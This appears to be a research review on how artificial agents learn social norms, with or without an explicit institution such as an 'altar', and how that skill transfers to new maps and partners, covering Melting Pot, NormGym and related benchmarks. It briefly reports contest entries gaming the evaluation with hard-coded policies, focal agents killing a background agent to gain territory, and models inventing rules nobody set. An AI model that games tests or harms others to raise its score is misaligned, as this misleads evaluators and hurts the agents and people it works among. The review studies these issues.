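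The way agents handled uncertainty probably contributed. In this experiment, each agent drew a fresh set of norms to follow every ten steps, according to how likely it thought each one was, instead of waiting until it was 95% sure. An agent on its way to clean the river could therefore drop the task halfway, leaving observers with less evidence that the obligation existed. A group that wrote down its obligations would not have this problem, as long as newborns knew where to find them.

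In the last experiment, three learners had no experienced agents to copy. Each tried out norms and watched the others do the same, and if two of them happened to avoid something, the third began to suspect a rule. To check whether the agents came to agree, the researchers compared the ordinary average of their beliefs in a norm with the geometric average (the cube root of their product), which is high only when all three believe in the norm. If two agents are 95% sure of a norm and the third is 1% sure, the ordinary average is 64%, but the geometric average is only 21%. For the leading norms, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric average then rose sharply, so the agents had converged on them.

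This shows that groups can converge, but not how reliably, because the averages cover only the five strongest norms that had ended above 95%. The agents also all started with the same low belief in every norm, and their beliefs diverged only as they tried things out. Agents that start with firm, conflicting beliefs would be a harder test. If one is certain that the apples by the river are off limits and another that they aren't, each will keep producing evidence against the other's view.

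Many of the norms that emerged were useless. A duty on egalitarians to clean the river was among the most common, apparently appearing in eight of the 13 runs. But a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty appeared just as often, and this ban would stop agents from walking over to clean the river. A ban on moving while facing east seems to have appeared in six runs. These agents never punished one another, so a group can get stuck on a poor norm just because its members are built to follow whatever they think the norm is.

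### Does a group need an explicit institution?

These experiments show that agents can settle on a rule, and pass some rules on, without a place that displays them. But each group had few rules to learn, and the agents had either a full record of sanctions or a list containing the answers. Hadfield conjectures that the problem is too hard without an institution when a group has many arbitrary rules.

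The more rules a group has, the longer a newcomer takes to learn them from sanctions alone. Suppose each sanction it sees is equally likely to enforce any of the group's rules. To see every rule enforced at least once, it has to see about 11 sanctions on average if there are five rules, and about 225 if there are fifty. The better the group obeys its rules, the longer this takes, because there are fewer violations to punish. A newcomer can sometimes guess a useful rule from its purpose, but it can't guess an arbitrary one that way, such as a rule against bright feathers on arrows.

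Sanctions are rare, but a newcomer can also learn from compliance, which happens all the time. The newcomer then has to distinguish rules from habits and coincidences, and the Bayesian learner did this badly even with 68 candidate norms. With a longer list, it would probably infer more false norms.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an institution. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute says a classification institution can be "entirely implicit", so that outsiders can discover it only by observing what people do and punish, or by asking them. Hadfield likewise counted a structured conversation around a fire as an institution in a talk. By this definition, a group of berry planters with classifiers already has an institution, and every stable group must have one. The conjecture can be tested only if "institution" means something an agent can identify and consult,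 such as an altar, a court or a council of elders.

The essay argues that small bands of hunter-gatherers probably managed without anything so explicit and settled what was acceptable by discussing it. As groups grow and become more varied, they meet more cases that the existing rules don't cover and disagree more about the cases the rules do cover, so they need an identifiable body to decide. The berry game is much closer to the small band, because its sixteen agents have to agree on one of three colours.

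An explicit institution also makes a rule easier to change, because it can signal the change to everyone, and a group guided only by its own past behaviour has no such signal. The essay gives the example of a legislature that makes seat belts compulsory, after which people adjust. If an altar in a blue field switched to red, every agent could start replanting at once. They would still lose berries while the field was mixed, but the first to plant red would no longer be punished for it.

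### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain norms without requiring an authority. They start with conventions, patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, from prison to a frown. A behaviour is normative if a convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and that convention is widespread among strangers, not just within a family.

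In their account, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person in effect asks "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and acts on the answer. For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana and remembers that she likes apples, so she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably choose the banana. The more precedents she remembers for a behaviour, the more likely she is to repeat it.

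Likewise, people sanction what they have seen others sanction, and each new sanction adds to the precedents. Everyone who sees or hears of a sanction also learns from it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the remark doesn't punish the prime minister. Similarly, every zap in the Classifier Norm Model trains the classifiers of agents that were nowhere near it.

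From this, Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt them, mainly by observing sanctions. The second conjecture, which they offer as a prediction of the theory and don't test, conflicts most directly with Hadfield's. The loss of obligations in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's ageing population gives some reason to doubt the first, though those agents were simple planners and had no sanctions to learn from.

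The theory's best argument against relying on an altar is that nobody can state some rules. People who share a culture largely agree on how close to stand to someone they are talking to, but they can't put the rule into words, so a legislature couldn't write it down and an altar couldn't display it as simply as a colour. An institution could publish examples instead, and the Knight essay proposes bodies that would issue sets of example judgements or refer doubtful cases to a jury. This would help an agent with contested cases, but it would be a slow way to learn thousands of everyday habits.

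Leibo and colleagues accept that institutions influence norms. They cite evidence that attitudes to gay marriage changed in response to its legalisation, which American states introduced at different times. They also cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to switch a whole group to a new convention. Four agents out of sixteen might therefore lead a group out of a blue field even without an altar, although the agents would first have to give up part of their harvest, and people who adopt a new convention don't usually face a loss like that.

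The two sides also assume different learners. Leibo and colleagues begin with actors that have already absorbed a human culture, and they say their approach explains less about how culture first arose. The agents in the altar experiments start with no prior knowledge, so they could need an altar even if actors that already recognise disapproval do not. However, prior knowledge helps less with arbitrary rules, and recent tests of language models give Hadfield's view some support. In *Reading the Room*, models with only a memory of past interactions failed to learn such rules from being shut out of a discussion. In *NormGym*, one model's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when it was told the norm.

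Being told the norm is easier than finding an institution and working out what it means. Neither result shows that better learners would still need an institution.

### A comparison that would decide it

The existing experiments can't settle the dispute by comparison with one another, because their designers gave the agents different kinds of help:

| | Altar in the berry game | Classifier Norm Model | Bayesian rule induction |
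|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence about the rule | The display, and rewards for correct zaps | Everyone's zaps | Everyone's actions |
| What determines the rule | The designers' choice | The group's early behaviour | Experienced agents, or early behaviour if there are none |
| Built-in reward | For punishing violators | For punishing as the group does | For obeying believed norms |

A fair test would put the same learners in the same game, with established members that always punish by the same rules. It would vary the number of arbitrary rules, from one to perhaps fifty, and the information available to a newcomer. Some newcomers could only watch nearby agents, some could also read a public record of past sanctions, and some could visit an altar that displayed all the rules. The record should be long enough to include every rule several times, so that the altar's only advantage is being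 easier to read.

Hadfield's conjecture predicts that newcomers without an altar will do reasonably well with one rule and fail with fifty. If newcomers with a record of sanctions did as well as those with an altar, a good record would be enough, and nobody would need to be in charge of it. If they did worse, the difficulty would be working out the rules from cases, which an explicit statement makes unnecessary. If newcomers that could only watch other agents also did as well, Leibo and colleagues would be right that observation is enough.

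The start-up problem needs a separate test because a group choosing its first rule has no established members to learn from. Experimenters could give some groups of classifier agents an altar that shows red, green or blue at random, and compare them with groups that have no altar. The colour should be random because designers who always showed red would be giving the group their own knowledge that red is better than blue. An altar that showed blue a third of the time would produce some poor norms. If groups with an altar still agreed sooner and more often than groups without one, the advantage would come from having a common signal, regardless of the rule's quality.

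## Designing a test of transfer to new settings

The altar experiments never moved their agents to a new world, so they don't show whether the agents would cooperate in one. To test transfer, experimenters train agents in some worlds and measure them in others. They can switch learning off before the move to measure what the agents can already do (zero-shot transfer), or leave it on and count the steps the agents need to reach a given standard. If a trained agent needs 2 million steps and an untrained one needs 12 million, a good deal has transferred, even if the trained agent could do nothing useful at first.

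### What can change

At least six things can differ between training and test:

| What changes | What success would suggest | How an agent could succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The rule on display | The agent matches its behaviour to the display | It memorised a response to each display, and the test reuses them |
| The altar's place or appearance | It looks for the altar | It copies its neighbours |
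| The map | Its skills don't depend on one layout | The new map closely resembles an old one |
| The partners | It can cooperate with agents it didn't learn alongside | The strangers behave like its old partners |
| The game | Consulting an institution helps with unfamiliar work | Steering and aiming carry over, and nothing else does |
| The reward for punishing | It has some other reason to punish | It punishes out of habit |

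It makes sense to change these one at a time before combining them. If an agent fails on a new map with a new altar colour, it may have misread the colour or got lost.

The reward for punishing needs a separate test, because an agent that has stopped learning can't respond to the loss of its 20-point reward. It would go on zapping violators even though it loses 10 points each time, so a zero-shot test would look like a success whatever the agent's motive. Experimenters would have to remove the reward, let the agent keep learning and see how long the punishment lasts. It would probably fade, because the second-order free-rider problem would return.

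### Competence and compliance

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give formal definitions of success in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A classification scheme C assigns 0 or 1 to every action in every state. Here, 1 means "not ok". A sanctioning scheme σ gives the probability of each response an agent might make to a violation it observes. A joint policy π\* describes how everyone behaves, including how they carry out the sanctions. Together these form a "C-σ sanctioning equilibrium" if no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In the berry game, C might assign 1 to planting green, σ might set a 30% chance that neighbours zap a green agent, and everyone would plant red under π\*.

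A newcomer doesn't know which equilibrium θ = (C, σ, π\*) it has entered, so it holds a belief about θ and updates that belief from what it observes. Its decision problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent learns from it. A walk to the altar produces no berries, but it is worthwhile if what the agent learns there helps it avoid enough penalties.

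Let μ be a probability distribution over the equilibria that the newcomer might meet, and let V_θ(π) be the long-run reward, after sanctions, that policy π earns under θ. A policy π is competent within ε if

E_μ[V_θ(π)] ≥ E_μ[V_θ(best policy for an agent that knows θ)] − ε.

How competent an agent appears depends on μ. If the altar always shows red, μ contains one rule, and an agent can reach ε = 0 by memorising it. If red, green and blue are equally likely, an agent that memorised red is right a third of the time. A claim of competence therefore means little unless the experimenters specify which worlds it covers.

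Without an altar, a newcomer may have to break a rule to discover it, which keeps ε above zero. Suppose one of three colours is approved and trying a wrong colour brings exactly one 10-point zap. A newcomer with no other information is equally likely to receive zero, one or two zaps before finding the approved colour, so it loses 10 points on average. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell still hypothesise that human groups share enough structure, including legible institutions, for newcomers to get ε quite low.

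Competence only measures what the agent earns. For compliance, the essay defines sanction regret, the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those in the equilibrium policy, with later ones counting for less:

SR(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) under π] − E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) under π\*].

An unpunished violation counts as much as a punished one. Suppose an agent has 50 chances per episode to take a forbidden apple worth 1 point. The others catch it 12% of the time, and being caught costs 10 points, so each forbidden apple loses it 0.2 points on average. An agent that knows the rule takes none and earns 200 points. Leaving discounting aside, compare it with two newcomers:

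| | Points per episode | Violations | Competent within 15 points? | Sanction regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | 200 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Poacher, which takes all 50 apples | 190 | 50 | Yes | 50 |
| Cautious agent, which also avoids a permitted area | 170 | 0 | No | 0 |

The poacher is competent but breaks the rules. The other agents zap it as punishment only about six times per episode, so an experimenter who counted zaps would miss most of its violations.

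The example works only because poaching loses a little. If the others caught the poacher 5% of the time, it would gain half a point on average from each forbidden apple. Leaving the apples alone would then no longer be an equilibrium, because any agent could do better by poaching. In an equilibrium where everyone poaches, the poacher would have zero regret despite its 50 violations. A transfer test should therefore report the number of violations as well as the regret.

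A larger gap here is that θ covers the rule, the sanctions and everyone's behaviour, but not the institution itself. An agent that works out the rule from a few zaps can be as competent as one that reads the altar. Experimenters can't distinguish these agents by the two scores, so they have to interfere with the altar.

### Cooperating with strangers

Melting Pot, the suite of test worlds that includes a version of the berry game, has the most developed protocol for testing agents with new partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) divides each test into a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules of movement. The agents under test are called the focal population, and the background population consists of agents they have never encountered. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

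In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive, while in visitor mode they are the minority. The berry game has sixteen places, so a resident test might mix twelve focal agents with four strangers, and a visitor test might put one focal agent among fifteen strangers. A visitor test can show whether a newcomer picks up the majority's conventions without retraining, which is close to what Hadfield means by normative competence.

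The Melting Pot suite grew from about 85 test scenarios in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to more than 250, on over 50 substrates. But agents may train on the substrate as much as their designers like. By design, the test changes their partners and keeps the same map and game.

A 2023 contest showed how this can go wrong. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, which had over 600 participants and four substrates, including the berry game and a game about cleaning up pollution. Scores were relative to earlier baselines, and a score above 1.0 beat the best of them. In the final, 8 of 23 teams scored above 1.0 on 51 held-out scenarios.

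The top entry was a set of hard-coded policies, one for each substrate. The policies distinguished focal agents from strangers, navigated with a standard search algorithm and avoided places where enemies might zap them. Because the designers knew the four substrates in advance, their entry could do well with strangers without learning anything about cooperation.

High scores also came partly at the expense of the background agents, which often earned little when a team's own agents earned a lot. Trivedi and colleagues found this especially severe among the hand-written policies. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others. In an analysis of eight entries, a team that ranked low overall had the highest estimated ability at the berry game.

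Twelve of the 51 held-out scenarios had come up in a ten-day practice round, during which teams saw their scores and could adjust their agents. The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. The contest therefore supports only the conclusion that some entries beat the baselines with unfamiliar partners in familiar worlds.

*Molten Pot* (2026) makes the problem harder by having agents learn offline, from about a terabyte of recorded play, with no chance to practise before the test. The benchmark has five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios. In the easiest setting, the background population stays the same. In another, the agent learns from the pooled records of all of a substrate's scenarios and has to handle various partners without being told which kind it faces. The hardest setting uses separate scenarios for training and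 testing to isolate one social change at a time.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), announcing a talk by the researcher Claude Formanek, reports that four standard offline algorithms all had clear trouble learning robust social behaviour, which it calls a "social robustness gap". Algorithms that earned high returns often failed when roles changed or when partners shifted their reciprocity threshold (roughly, how much cooperation they need to see before they cooperate). An altar-trained agent could have the same problem if the strangers in a new world punish less readily than its old partners did.

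### Why old partners can be a crutch

Agents sometimes fail with strangers because they have learned to rely on their partners' work. Suppose a task gives two players 1 point each if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4 points. If one works and the other idles, the worker gets 0.6 and the idler gets 1. Neither gains by changing alone, so the policies they have learned are stable. But if an experimenter pairs the idler with an idler from another group, both get nothing.

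*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) found that independent PPO consistently learned arrangements of this kind. The agents in *Altared Environments* also learned by independent PPO, so some agents in a population might do most of the planting while others mainly punish or eat. Because the group's total would not show this, a transfer test has to try each agent separately.

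The proposed remedy trains each agent to expect a somewhat worse partner than the one it has. If x is the agent's own strategy, y its partners' actual strategy and p an imagined alternative, the agent maximises

min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, y)],

where U is its expected payoff and KL measures how far p departs from y. A larger τ makes it cheaper for the imagined partners to depart from their usual behaviour, so the agent prepares for worse. An idler does badly under this objective, since the worst thing its partner could do is stop working.

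In one example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for effort. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, for a total of 67%. With moderate risk aversion (τ = 1, when the weight on randomness in their choices is also 1), each supplies 40%, for a total of 80%. Too much risk aversion lowers their payoffs.

On several collaborative tasks, Qu and colleagues found that agents trained this way cooperated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than ordinary PPO agents did. But all players in their games share a reward, whereas in the berry game each agent keeps what it eats. The method would still be a useful comparison, because it might improve cooperation with strangers without any institution.

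### Language models in unfamiliar scenarios

A contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 applied the same protocol to agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reports on the contest and describes five text-based substrates. In one, workers decide whether to join a strike that raises everyone's wages. In another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Unlike the Melting Pot contest, this one varied the time and place of the story as well as the partners.

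Twenty-five teams submitted agents. On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline. Results varied widely, with the average approaching 0.9 in one scenario.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents scored between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the ability in the contest closest to enforcing a norm.

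These scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model far weaker than today's best. Several participants also reported much higher scores in development than in the final, so their agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios. The pattern does carry over, with enforcement and convention-following among the agents' weaker abilities.

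None of these studies has an altar where agents can look up the local convention. A visitor in Melting Pot has to infer the convention from what others do, so neither failure nor success with strangers shows whether it could use an altar. The studies do offer some warnings for designing a test that has one. Agent designers will exploit whatever they know in advance about the test worlds, a good average can hide a failure in one world, and the focal agents' reward can rise because another agent's falls.

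### A test for altar-trained agents

The berry game would be a reasonable place to start, with sixteen agents and the zapping payoffs from *Altared Environments*. The altar should show a randomly chosen colour in every training episode.

A better method than reserving blue for the test is to draw three new berry colours for each training episode from a colour wheel, leaving out one-sixth of the wheel for the test. No colour is then always wrong, so the agents have to match the berries to the altar. If blue berries grew in training but the altar never approved them, the agents would learn that planting blue is always punishable. Failure at test might then reflect this lesson rather than an inability to read the altar.

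All berries should be worth 1 point, so that agents don't learn to default to one colour. Each agent's input should show which planting beam produces which colour. The agents would train on twenty maps, with five more held out. The altar could stand anywhere except near the edge. It should show a wrong colour in one training episode in ten, because agents that only see a correct altar can't learn that it is sometimes wrong.

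Several comparison groups are needed to interpret the results:

| Comparison group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The altar shows a meaningless pattern | Provides the landmark and the memory slot without the rule |
| The altar always shows red | Repeats the original design |
| The right colour is in the slot from the start | Separates failing to find the rule from failing to follow it |
| Agents with the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues, and no altar | Tests whether public sanctions are enough |
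| Risk-averse agents, and no altar | Tests whether less dependence on old partners is enough |
| A hand-written agent that reads the altar and obeys it | Shows what reading is worth in each test world |

All the learning agents should have a working memory. The classifiers would have to keep learning during the test. Each group needs perhaps ten separately trained populations, because sixteen agents that learned together influence one another and so count as a single result.

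For the main test, the experimenters switch off the learning of policies and put one agent among fifteen scripted residents that enforce the rule. The field starts with mostly the wrong colour, so a newcomer that copies the majority breaks the rule. (*NormGym* similarly arranges its test episodes so that an agent taking the shortest path violates the norm.) The residents plant nothing for the first 200 steps and start out grey, so the newcomer can't copy them either. The experimenters then vary the altar:

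| Altar at test | Expected of an agent that reads it |
|---|---|
| True, in a held-out colour on a held-out map | Plants the colour shown |
| Blank | Does no better than the group trained with a meaningless pattern |
| Moved to the edge of the map | Takes longer to find it, then plants the colour shown |
| False | Plants the colour shown, then gives it up after a few zaps |
| Two altars, of which the residents enforce one | Settles on the colour that the residents enforce |

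The false-altar test needs a standard for how soon the agent should stop following the altar. Suppose the residents zap a violator in 30% of encounters and mistakenly zap a compliant agent in 5%. An agent that plants the altar's colour is therefore six times as likely to be zapped in an encounter if the altar is wrong. Based on its training, the agent should start with odds of 1 to 9 that the altar is wrong. If it plants the colour shown and is zapped in its next encounter, the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The altar's colour is still the most likely to be right, at 60% against 20% for each of the others. If the agent is zapped again in the following encounter, the probability that the altar is wrong rises to 80%, and the agent should switch.

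With two altars, the agent would have to tell which institution is the right one, as in *Normative Modules*. The residents should also share a pointless habit that nobody enforces, such as circling the altar before planting. An agent that copies this habit may be imitating its neighbours rather than learning what they punish. In *Reading the Room*, language-model agents copied such habits along with the real norm, even when the experimenters penalised the copying.

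Experimenters can estimate ε from the shortfall in points relative to the group that starts with the right colour. To measure compliance, the environment should count every violation, including those in a stretch of each episode when the residents stop punishing. To measure enforcement, experimenters can subtract the rate at which an agent zaps compliant agents within range from the rate at which it zaps violators. An agent that zaps 30% of violators and 5% of the others scores 25 percentage points, and one that zaps everybody equally scores zero. Experimenters should also report the residents' return, in case the newcomer does well by driving them off.

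A further stage would move the agents to the apple game and let them keep learning. Suppose fresh agents need 12 million steps to reach a given harvest, agents from the meaningless-pattern group need 6 million, and altar-trained agents need 3 million. The altar-trained agents save 9 million steps, but 6 million of those are saved because the agents already know how to move and aim. Only the other 3 million could be due to the altar. Without the meaningless-pattern group, an experimenter might attribute all 9 million to the altar.

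The experimenters should decide before the test what would count as failure. An agent that ignores the altar will choose the approved colour for its first planting about a third of the time. If altar-trained agents do no better than this with held-out colours on held-out maps, the skill hasn't transferred, even if they eat many berries. It also hasn't transferred if they choose correctly just as often when the altar is blank, because they must be getting the rule from somewhere else. An agent that keeps planting a false altar's colour after ten zaps has learned to obey a sign but not to find out what the group will punish.

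## How well newcomers learn an unfamiliar norm and carry it to a new layout

Nobody appears to have run such a test with altar-trained agents. The closest existing experiment is *NormGym*, a benchmark that Hadfield built with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. It places a newcomer in a community that already has a norm, allows 200 steps to work out the norm, and then tests the newcomer on the same map and on a different one. NormGym has no altar, so the newcomer has to learn from what the others do and who gets penalised.

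### Fifty arbitrary norms

The community lives on a grid laid out as one of ten public places, such as a café, a bank or a library. It has six to ten members, whose orange, green or blue shirts mark their social group. At each step an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as going to the counter and then leaving by a door. It earns 10 points for each part it completes and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision it causes and 20 for each violation of the norm.

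A single violation therefore cancels the reward for the errand. A newcomer that finishes in 30 steps earns 17 points if it complies and −3 if it breaks the norm once. An agent that knows the norm does clearly better by following it, whereas the poacher in the earlier example lost only a little by breaking the rule.

Nothing physically prevents a violation. When one happens, the environment deducts the points and marks the offender with a red cross, which everyone can see for one step. The norms fall into four families:

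| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step left from the counter, then straight away from it |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right |

All fifty are silly rules, but the families differ in what a newcomer has to notice. A newcomer can learn the access norm by watching which door stays unused, but under the allocation norm, an orange newcomer that copies a green agent will leave by the wrong door.

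### Two hundred steps to learn, then a test

The newcomer always learns in the café. Most of the other agents follow the norm, but one ignores it so that the newcomer can see violations. Agents that finish their errands are replaced by new ones. The newcomer also starts again with a new errand, but it keeps its memory.

After every step, a language-model newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Its prompt includes the latest guess, the last ten steps with the reasoning behind each move, and up to five older steps at which the newcomer itself received a penalty.

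After 200 steps, the experimenters freeze the guess. The newcomer then plays three new episodes in the café and three in another layout, wearing each shirt colour once in each place. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes both parts of its errand without a violation. A second measure, task success, ignores violations and gives half credit for each part.

Joint success requires finishing the errand because an agent could avoid most violations by standing still. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a planner that ignores the norm finishes every errand but never achieves joint success.

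### Results in the café and elsewhere

Each percentage for an artificial agent comes from 150 episodes, three for each norm:

| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
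| Deep-RL agents, convolutional network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Deep-RL agents, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Humans, best attempt at each of 25 norms | 88% | 88% | 100% |

The two best models did almost as well in the new layout. Opus 5 fell from 83 successes to 77 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 66 to 61, and both drops could easily be chance. A model forms only one final belief about each norm and uses it in all six test episodes, so the effective sample is 50 learning runs per model. With so few runs, even the 11-percentage-point gap between the two models could be chance.

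GPT-5.6 Sol's average stayed steady, but its results changed more within each type of norm. On access norms it fell from 25 successes out of 36 to 16. On procedure norms it rose from 15 out of 33 to 19, and on queues from 10 out of 48 to 14. One possible reason is that a rule about turns means the same on any map, whereas the model may have described a forbidden zone by its row and column in the café, which would be useless elsewhere.

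Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm, especially with queues. Telling the model the queue norm raised joint success in the café from 20.8% to 91.7%. Its results when told the norm also give a rough upper limit on what an altar could add, since even a perfectly clear altar at the entrance could do little more than state the norm.

The human figure counts only the best performance on each norm, so it doesn't show that people are better at this than Opus 5. The researchers recruited 50 people online and gave each of them two norms from a random set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. If an attempt either succeeds completely or fails, and a typical person succeeds 41% of the time, the chance that at least one of four people succeeds is 1 − 0.59⁴, or 88%. The researchers only wanted to check that people can solve the tasks, and the best attempt is enough for that.

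A newcomer might also succeed by copying the other agents, since they all comply in the test episodes. To check this, the researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move under the door norms. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, both of which forbid a door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

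### A learned policy and a stated rule

The deep-RL agents in the table are deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each possible move and take the move with the highest estimate. For each norm, the researchers trained a separate network for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as a language model had. The better of the two designs still reached only 12.7%.

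Many of these networks seem to have learned from the penalties to stand still. Under a norm against moving on two consecutive turns, an agent that walks 30 steps without pausing breaks the norm 29 times and loses 580 points, while an agent that waits through a whole test episode loses 10. In the café tests, the networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. They had no joint successes on procedure or coordination norms.

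On new layouts, joint successes fell from 19 to 3 for one design and from 12 to 3 for the other. This might suggest that rules transfer but policies don't. A Q-network carries over only the estimates of each move's value that it learned in one café, whereas a language model carries over a sentence such as "don't leave through the bottom door", which applies wherever there is a bottom door.

But much of this fall comes from trouble navigating an unfamiliar map rather than from the norms. Simple networks trained without any penalties finished every errand in the café, but their task success on new layouts was only 23.7%. When an agent can't find its way to the doors, its behaviour gives little evidence about whether it remembers which one is forbidden.

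Training on more maps might fix this. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), adding a second layout to the training raised a PPO policy's success from 34.3% to 57.9% with the same amount of experience, though each figure comes from a single training run. The language models also started with a large advantage, because their earlier training had already covered what doors and queues are.

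The comparison does support keeping the rule separate from navigation. A Q-network trained on one norm has nowhere to store a different one, so it must be retrained when the rule changes. With a language model, the rule can be changed by replacing one sentence. An altar with a memory slot could give a small trained network a similar advantage, because the slot would hold the current rule while the policy handled movement.

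### Learning from one's own penalties

To track learning at each step, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written belief from 1 to 7 against the true norm, producing 70,000 scores. Human raters checked 300 of these scores, agreeing with 70% and disagreeing with 14%. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although many were still wrong. Over the remaining 150 steps, the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised.

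They may have settled too early on a partly correct belief. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found something similar when college students and AI agents played games with unfamiliar rules. After an episode with a lower score, 33% of the students' next attempts beat their previous record, but only 22% of the agents' did. The agents also repeated more of their previous moves, which helps once a strategy is good but hurts while it is still mediocre.

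Models in *NormGym* moved their beliefs towards the true norm mostly in response to their own violations. Other agents' violations had less effect, and their compliant behaviour had almost none. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none received a red cross. The model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself.

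In this community every violation brings a penalty, so a single unpunished move should have ruled out the belief. The Bayesian agents described earlier would have lowered their confidence after each unpunished move. The human participants mostly reported relying on watching others or on both kinds of evidence.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference between a model's own violations and those of others. First, the memory records the newcomer's own penalties in text, but another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the picture for one step, so the evidence is lost unless the model writes it down at once. Second, an agent's own penalty is usually a surprise. If the agent was trying to comply, the penalty shows that its belief was wrong or incomplete, whereas it may have expected another agent's penalty.

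Neither feature fully explains the 173 ignored moves, because the model could see the other agents' positions in every prompt and those moves contradicted its belief. Experimenters could measure the format's effect by listing every agent's moves and penalties in the text. If the difference disappeared, the models would need better records more than better reasoning.

Results are more favourable in group chats, where all the evidence is text. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) places a model in a chat whose members follow an unstated norm and react when the model breaks it. After such a reaction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course 84.3% of the time. It also committed fewer further violations when it had seen more examples of the norm before its first one. This correlation also held for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for four weaker models. It does not establish that the examples helped,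 because a model that goes a long time before its first violation may simply be facing an easier norm.

Stronger evidence comes from *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), in which a model reads a chat and writes the next message. Nobody is penalised, so the model can learn the group's norm only from how the others behave. Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 scenarios, and in 81.6% when the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern might apply. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 36.8% to 84.2%, though it was also the judge. GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed.

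Some models can learn a norm from what others do, at least when it is an ordinary habit of conversation, such as answering bad news with practical advice. *NormGym* already instructs the newcomer to infer the group's norm, so a missing hint can't explain the weaker results there. The newcomer may struggle to track up to nine other agents across a map, or to think of a rule as odd as forming a bent queue.

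Paying more attention to others doesn't always help either. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. A simple algorithm earned more when its agents could watch one another. Three small language models showed no clear benefit from watching, and one earned about a fifth less. That model's agents usually copied options better than any they had found alone, but the group then tried fewer options overall.

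The models in *NormGym* also inferred rules that didn't exist. Opus 5's final beliefs often contained four or more rules, and 43% of its rules were invented. In one case it described a bent queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. The scoring hardly discourages this, because a newcomer that obeys three imaginary rules along with the real one still achieves a joint success if it finishes its errand in time. In practice, the extra rules might make such an agent unnecessarily slow.

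### Training on related norms

The researchers then tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate training run for each family. The test norms closely resembled the training norms. For example, a model trained on "move only on odd-numbered turns" was tested on "move only on even-numbered turns".

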